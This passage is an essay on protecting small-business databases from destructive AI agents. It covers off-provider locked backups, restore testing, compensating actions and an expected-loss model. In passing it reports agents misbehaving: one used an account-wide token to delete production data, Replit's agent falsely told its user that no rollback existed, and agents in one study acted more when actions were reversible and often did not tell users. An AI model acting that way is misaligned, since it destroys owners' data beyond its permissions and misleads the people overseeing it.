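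However, following the guide exactly doesn't quite achieve this. It tells readers to create the bucket inside the same Railway project and mentions storage outside Railway only as an alternative. A token with power over the whole account, like the one PocketOS's agent found, could presumably delete that bucket too. The guide also suggests having the nightly program delete old dumps, which means giving it a key that can also delete new ones.

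That key is stored in the project's variables, where Railway customers keep passwords and other settings. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway's systems and decrypted some of these variables. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of affected workspaces at up to about 100,000, or 1.85% of the total. Anyone who obtained a shop's variables this way might have both the database password and the key to its backups.

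### A backup that the agent can't delete

The shop's owner can avoid most of these problems by turning the arrangement round, so that the backup account fetches the data and production holds no key to the backups at all:

1. The owner opens an account with a different storage company. Its password is never on the computer where the agent works, or in the shop's project.
2. A small program in that account logs in to the shop's database every night, using a database user that can only read, and saves a dump.
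3. The storage company locks each dump for 35 days.
4. Once a month, the owner restores the latest dump to an empty database and looks at it.

If an agent then finds the owner's most powerful Railway token, it can destroy the live database and everything else in the Railway account. It can also stop new dumps by changing the read-only user's password, but it can't delete existing ones. The read-only user can still see every customer's details, so the owner has to guard the backup account against theft.

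The lock in the third step protects the backups if the backup account's password leaks. With a retention lock, the storage service blocks any attempt to delete or overwrite a file before a set date. Amazon's S3 offers one called Object Lock, and in its strictest mode even the account's owner can't lift it early. Railway's API also has a command to "lock" a backup, but Railway describes this as preventing the backup from expiring, not as blocking deletion. The drawback of a strict lock is that if a customer asks the shop to erase their details, copies will remain in the locked dumps for up to 35 days.

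A backup with a second company is useful even when the main cloud provider already keeps copies in several places. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud accidentally deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. The fund had copies in more than one region, but it kept its data only because it also had a backup with another company. In May 2026, Google blocked Railway's own account, which took Railway offline. Neither incident involved an agent, but a customer whose only backups were inside the blocked account would still have lost access to them.

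Dumps are cheap to store. At Railway's price of $0.015 per GB a month, 35 nightly dumps of a 20 GB database would cost about $10.50 a month, and less in practice because `pg_dump` can compress them. Their main drawback is that a nightly dump, like any daily backup, lacks the orders placed after it. Owners therefore need point-in-time recovery for everyday mistakes, and dumps in case an agent deletes the history that point-in-time recovery relies on.

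### Testing the restore

A backup can also be useless even if nobody has touched it. Mikhalev (2026), in *Backups Verified by Restore*, describes a job that reported "OK" for twelve days while it backed up a volume that nothing was writing to. The job ran as configured, but every archive was empty. Checking that the job succeeded, or even that a file existed, would not have caught this. Mikhalev also found that the automated tests for 47 of his published templates had never run the templates' restore scripts.

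Railway's guide makes the same point and describes a restore drill. The customer creates a scratch database, loads the latest dump into it, compares each table's row count with production and checks a few recent records. The guide recommends recording how long the restore took and how old the dump was, since these are the customer's real recovery time and recovery point.

For the shop, one query catches both an empty backup and a stale one:

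```
SELECT COUNT(*), MAX(created_at) FROM orders;
```

If the newest order in last night's dump is twelve days old, the job has been copying the wrong thing.

The guide's drill loads the dump onto the same server as the live database, so it tests whether the file is readable, but not whether the owner could rebuild the shop if the server and the Railway project were gone. It also uses the production database's main password, so an agent asked to run the drill would hold the credential whose misuse the backup is meant to protect against. Restoring to a server in the backup account avoids both problems. It also lets the owner see what else the dump lacks, such as the shop's uploaded photos, its stored keys and the settings that connect it to its payment company, while these can still be copied from the original shop.

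## What a restore cannot undo, and when damage is tolerable

Even a well-tested backup can restore only the data the shop had stored. Suppose an agent runs the `UPDATE` with the missing condition and marks every order as shipped. This triggers the shop's app to email 400 customers within minutes that their parcels are on the way, and to charge their cards an average of €60 each. An hour later, the owner repairs the table from a side copy. Every row is now correct, including the orders that arrived after the mistake, so no restore could have done better. But the repair doesn't retract the emails or refund the €24,000 charged too early.

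### What remains after a perfect restore

A restore cannot recover lost time. If the owner closed the shop during the repair, some customers bought elsewhere. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, treats the time and computing an agent has used as sunk costs. PocketOS apparently got all its data back, but its customers had still spent a weekend without it.

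The emails and payments also remain. Correcting the `status` column doesn't remove a message from anyone's inbox or return money to a card.

Disclosure is harder to repair than either. If the agent had mixed up the customers' email addresses instead, the app might have sent order confirmations, with names and home addresses, to strangers. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are, and classes deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored message. An agent with read-only access can also cause this kind of harm, without making any change to the database that a restore could reverse.

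People and programs may also have acted on the wrong figures before the restore. The shop's owner might have seen 400 shipped orders and bought new stock to replace them. HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5* gives an example from a larger company. An agent wrongly downgrades a possible sale, the quarterly forecast recalculates, and a third system moves staff to other work. Somebody spots the mistake an hour later, but correcting the sales record doesn't reverse the staff move. HYCU sells backup products, so it has an interest in stressing such risks, but the example is plausible.

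Finally, the restored database may not match systems outside it. For example, a rollback can erase the app's record of a refund. Here, the app could charge all 400 customers again when their parcels actually ship. Google warns in the documentation for ADK, its kit for building agents, that rewinding a session doesn't manage external dependencies. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in all ten trials, agents restored to a checkpoint repeated an outside action they had already completed, compared with none of ten trials without a restore.

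### Why a refund is not an undo

The shop can refund the 400 charges. A refund is a compensating action, a new action that counteracts an earlier one. The idea comes from Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, who wanted to stop long database tasks from locking data for hours. They split such a task, which they called a saga, into steps that each commit separately. For each step T that the system might have to reverse, a programmer writes a compensating step C. The database then guarantees that one of these two sequences runs:

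```
T1, T2, ..., Tn
T1, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C1
```

Either the whole task succeeds, or it stops after step j and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

Garcia-Molina and Salem use airline reservations to explain how compensation differs from restoring the old state. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and a saga adds one. Two other people then book, which makes 43. If the saga fails, writing back the old figure of 40 would erase both people's bookings. The compensating step subtracts one instead, leaving the correct figure of 42.

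A refund likewise leaves the charge in place and adds a second payment back to the customer. The customer goes without the money for a few days, and if the charge overdrew their account, the shop's refund won't cover the bank's fee. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a letter sent by mistake with another that explains the problem, and asking the bank to stop payment on a cheque. They note that it may be impossible to compensate for firing a missile.

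Compensation can also fail. If a compensating step has a bug, the system can neither finish the saga nor cancel it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having a person fix the step by hand. A few of the shop's 400 refunds might fail because customers had closed their accounts, and the owner would have to contact those customers individually.

Stopping an agent halfway can do similar damage. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history, and a security monitor rightly halts the process, which protects the user's data but loses them the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching a compensating action to the permission itself, so that the authority to make a payment comes with a prepared way to deal with a failure.

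Sagas suit tasks whose steps a programmer knows in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. Researchers have tried several solutions. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM (2025), in which a language model writes the compensating actions while planning the task, and STRATUS, in which an "undo agent" keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots of an agent's files and running programs with a record of how to reverse its changes to outside services. When the agent changes a database row, for example, the system saves the old values in the same transaction. On administrative tasks, this added 1% to 3% to the time an agent took.

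*Planarian* depends on a working compensating action, according to the comparison of such systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). These methods also seem to have stayed in research. Hapuarachchi's *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined 38 coding agents and other agent programs and found none that compensated for an agent's effects on outside systems.

### The case for tolerating mistakes

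A result is often easier to judge than a plan. A shop owner who can't read SQL learns little from a proposed `ALTER TABLE` command, but can see at once that the order page is broken. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early system for running agents' actions, therefore proposed letting the agent act first and having a person check the outcome. The system would keep a way to undo the action where possible, for example by copying an email before deleting it. If an action couldn't be undone, the user would limit the agent's access so that any damage would be tolerable. Patil and colleagues suggest that someone might accept a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to deal with their bank.

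Replit's engineers Brewster and Chávez apply similar reasoning to app building. If an agent works on an isolated copy that the platform can reverse, the platform can relax the agent's restrictions. This makes sense because a restriction slows down every task, including the many that would have gone well, while a restore takes time only after a mistake. Restrictions also prevent only the mistakes that somebody foresaw. Few people would think to forbid every possible faulty `UPDATE`, but a copy made before the command can repair the table whatever the fault was.

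Some tasks even require mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe an agent looking for a replacement crew for a delayed flight. For each possible crew, it might try dozens of database updates on separate copies, then roll back every attempt except the one a person chooses. The agent couldn't search this way if it were forbidden to make bad changes.

The usual alternative, having a person approve each action, protects less than it seems to. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle agents' permission requests. About a fifth said they approved requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The real figures may be higher, since people tend to underreport their own carelessness. A platform that replaces some approvals with a reliable undo may therefore lose very little protection.

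Railway applies the principle to live systems as well. Abdelwahab describes a philosophy in which "every action is undo-able", data is destroyed slowly and recovered quickly, and no single click comes close to causing permanent loss. Railway therefore waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, which protects the owner whether the deletion came from an agent, a faulty script or their own mistake.

For a development database that holds only invented data, these arguments are very strong.

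### The case against relying on recovery

The weakest assumption in the case for tolerating damage is that somebody will notice it in time. Patil and colleagues acknowledged that when feedback comes late, a system may already have built further changes on an error. Suppose an agent changes the shop's product weights from grams to kilograms but leaves the delivery calculator expecting grams, so the shop undercharges for delivery. By the time the owner finds out from the courier's invoice three weeks later, hundreds of real orders contain the wrong charge. As with overwritten prices, restoring an earlier copy can't correct them.

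Owners can also easily overlook the later work that an in-place restore discards. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, then had a second writer change another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text and erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions preserved that work, but when both edits had changed the same line, a person had to decide what to keep. In a test on SQLite, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Dropping the table returned the database exactly to its original state, but also deleted the row. These were small tests on invented data, but they show why an owner can't judge a restore only by whether the old data is back.

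Recovery also needs someone who knows how to do it. Replit's agent told Lemkin that Replit had no working rollback, and he believed it for perhaps a day. Supabase points out that vibe coders have no security team and often build and publish alone. The agent may not help either. Abdelwahab observes that people tend to stop and ask for help when they notice a mistake, while agents tend to keep going and can make things worse while trying to fix it.

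The public record of recovery attempts is poor. Hapuarachchi collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features with agents on real work, including approval prompts and logs as well as undo:

| Outcome | All reports | Rollback or undo only |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 19 | 1 |
| Any other outcome | 109 | 14 |

Of the 109 reports, 54 described partial recoveries, 45 described failures and 10 were unclear. In one, a user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. In another, Kilo Code's "revert" undid the main agent's edits but not those made by the helper agents it had started. The reports show that a feature can work as designed and still lose something the user wanted to keep. The counts aren't failure rates, because most of the reports come from pages for reporting faults, and someone whose undo worked has little reason to post there.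 Most also concern files and agent sessions, not hosted databases.

Saved copies may also remove the need for approval less often than their advocates expect. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks under a policy that requires approval before actions that are hard to reverse. The policy would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. Saving a copy first would have removed only one of them, because almost none of the actions were private file changes that the copy could fully reverse. A platform that snapshots whole databases would probably remove more requests, but payments and messages would still need approval.

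### Whether easy undo leads to looser permissions

People may take more risks when they expect someone or something else to bear the consequences, a problem known as moral hazard. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that readily available rollbacks could give developers less reason to build good oversight and users less reason to watch their agents. Bhatia and Neuman similarly hypothesize that developers might put less effort into checking that an agent has understood what the user wants, but they offer no data.

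No published study appears to have measured whether people give agents wider permissions once they have a reliable undo. The closest evidence is a survey by Salerno and colleagues. In it, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% said they were more likely to do so when safeguards constrained risky actions. Three of the 18 people interviewed said they paid less attention in a controlled environment. But one interviewee who relied on backups and Git still preferred to delete files personally, and 69.2% of survey respondents said they were less likely to let an agent delete files.

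These statements describe what people would do, and they concern isolation more than undo. Relaxing permissions on an isolated copy is sensible. It becomes a problem only if the owner carries the habit over to live data, which the survey didn't test.

There is some evidence that agents, too, are more willing to act when an action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents on tasks in which a tool showed them only part of the relevant information. In one version of the test, four of the agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted didn't tell the user in at least half of the runs in which they acted. If a platform tells its agent that everything is reversible, the agent may therefore make more mistakes and report few of them.

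### A model of the expected loss

The two sides are partly arguing about different quantities, which a simple formula can separate:

```
expected loss = p × (D + C + E + f × V)
```

- `p` is the chance of a destructive action in a month.
- `D` is the cost of downtime.
- `C` is the cost of changes lost in the restore.
- `E` is the cost of irreversible effects outside the database, including refunds and apologies.
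- `f` is the chance that the restore fails.
- `V` is the value of the data.

The following numbers are invented. A prototype has no users yet, and its owner could re-enter its data in a weekend of work worth €600. A small business that takes bookings for boat trips has records worth €200,000. Its agent changes the dates of all upcoming trips, and the app emails the new dates to customers. If somebody notices the same day, missed trips and compensation cost €6,000. In both cases, `p` is 5%.

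| | Prototype, no backup | Prototype, checkpoints | Bookings, untested daily backup | Bookings, tested recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtime, `D` | €50 | €10 | €2,000 | €400 |
| Lost changes, `C` | €0 (included in `V`) | €20 | €2,400 | €100 |
| Outside effects, `E` | €0 | €0 | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| Failed restore, `f × V` | 100% of €600 = €600 | 5% of €600 = €30 | 10% of €200,000 = €20,000 | 1% of €200,000 = €2,000 |
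| Loss per mistake | €650 | €60 | €30,400 | €8,500 |
| Expected loss per month | €32.50 | €3 | €1,520 | €425 |

"Tested recovery" means point-in-time recovery to a side copy, plus a backup that the agent can't delete and that the owner has practised restoring. It reduces the booking business's expected loss by 72%, mainly by making a failed restore less likely. But it doesn't reduce the €6,000 of outside effects, so their share of the loss per mistake rises from a fifth to about 71%. Even with instant, flawless recovery, the business would expect to lose €300 a month.

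Restricting the agent lowers `p`, which multiplies every term. Once the business has tested recovery, making recovery flawless would save another €125 a month, while halving the chance of a destructive action would save €212.50. An owner with no working backup should fix that first, but once there is a good backup, limiting what the agent can do may save more.

In the model, tested recovery cuts the cost of each mistake by a factor of about 3.6, but moral hazard could cancel that benefit. If the owner then relaxes the agent's permissions so far that `p` rises from 5% to more than about 18%, the business's expected loss is higher than it was with the untested backup and the more restricted agent.

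Slow detection can do almost as much harm as an untested backup. If outside effects cost another €6,000 for each day the wrong dates remain, and nobody notices until the fourth day, `E` reaches €24,000 and the expected loss rises from €425 to €1,325 a month.

An average loss can also obscure a rare disaster. Each month, the booking business has a one in 2,000 chance (5% of 1%) of suffering a destructive action and then failing to restore its data. That risk adds only €100 to the average monthly loss, but such a failure could close the business. `f` can also depend on what the agent does. If the agent's token can delete the backups too, the restore may fail just when the business needs it, and the loss per mistake rises from €8,500 to more than €200,000.

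The owner may also leave other people's losses out of the calculation. A family that misses its boat trip may never ask for compensation, and a customer may never find out that a stranger got their address.

### When a destructive action is tolerable

Giving an agent more freedom makes sense when the work it saves is worth more than the added risk. If more freedom raised `p` from 5% to 50% for the prototype with checkpoints, the expected loss would grow by €27 a month, which is perhaps the value of an hour of the owner's time. For the booking business with tested recovery, the same change would increase it by €3,825 a month.

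For a single destructive action to be tolerable, every term inside the brackets has to be small. That requires the following:

- The action can't trigger payments, messages or disclosures before somebody has checked it.
- A copy from before the action exists where the agent can't delete it, and the owner has restored from such a copy before.
- Somebody will notice the damage before others act on the wrong data, and before the restore window closes.
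- The person who notices can start the restore without waiting for a support team.
- The restore keeps any legitimate changes made since the mistake.
- The owner, and anyone else the data concerns, could bear the loss if the restore failed.

A development database with invented data and test accounts for email and payments easily meets all of these conditions, but a live booking database usually fails the first, however good its backups are.

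Waghmare and Sufi set similar conditions for agents' actions in general. An action is exactly restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They suggest letting an agent take such actions freely and report them afterwards. The agent should ask before taking an action that needs compensation, unless the user has approved a budget for these in advance, and should never take an irreversible action on its own. *Parallax* (2026) also recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems, and keeps rollback for mistakes that get past every other check.

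Users also need to know which effects a rollback can't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback screen that marks them. For the shop, such a screen would offer to correct 400 orders and warn that 400 emails and 400 charges would remain.

Platforms can also make more mistakes tolerable by delaying their outside effects. Guo and colleagues note that a system can cancel an action it has staged but can't undo an effect it has released. The shop's app could hold any batch of more than 20 emails or charges until the owner confirms it. The agent's faulty `UPDATE` would then have left 400 emails and 400 charges in a queue, and the owner could have deleted them after repairing the table.
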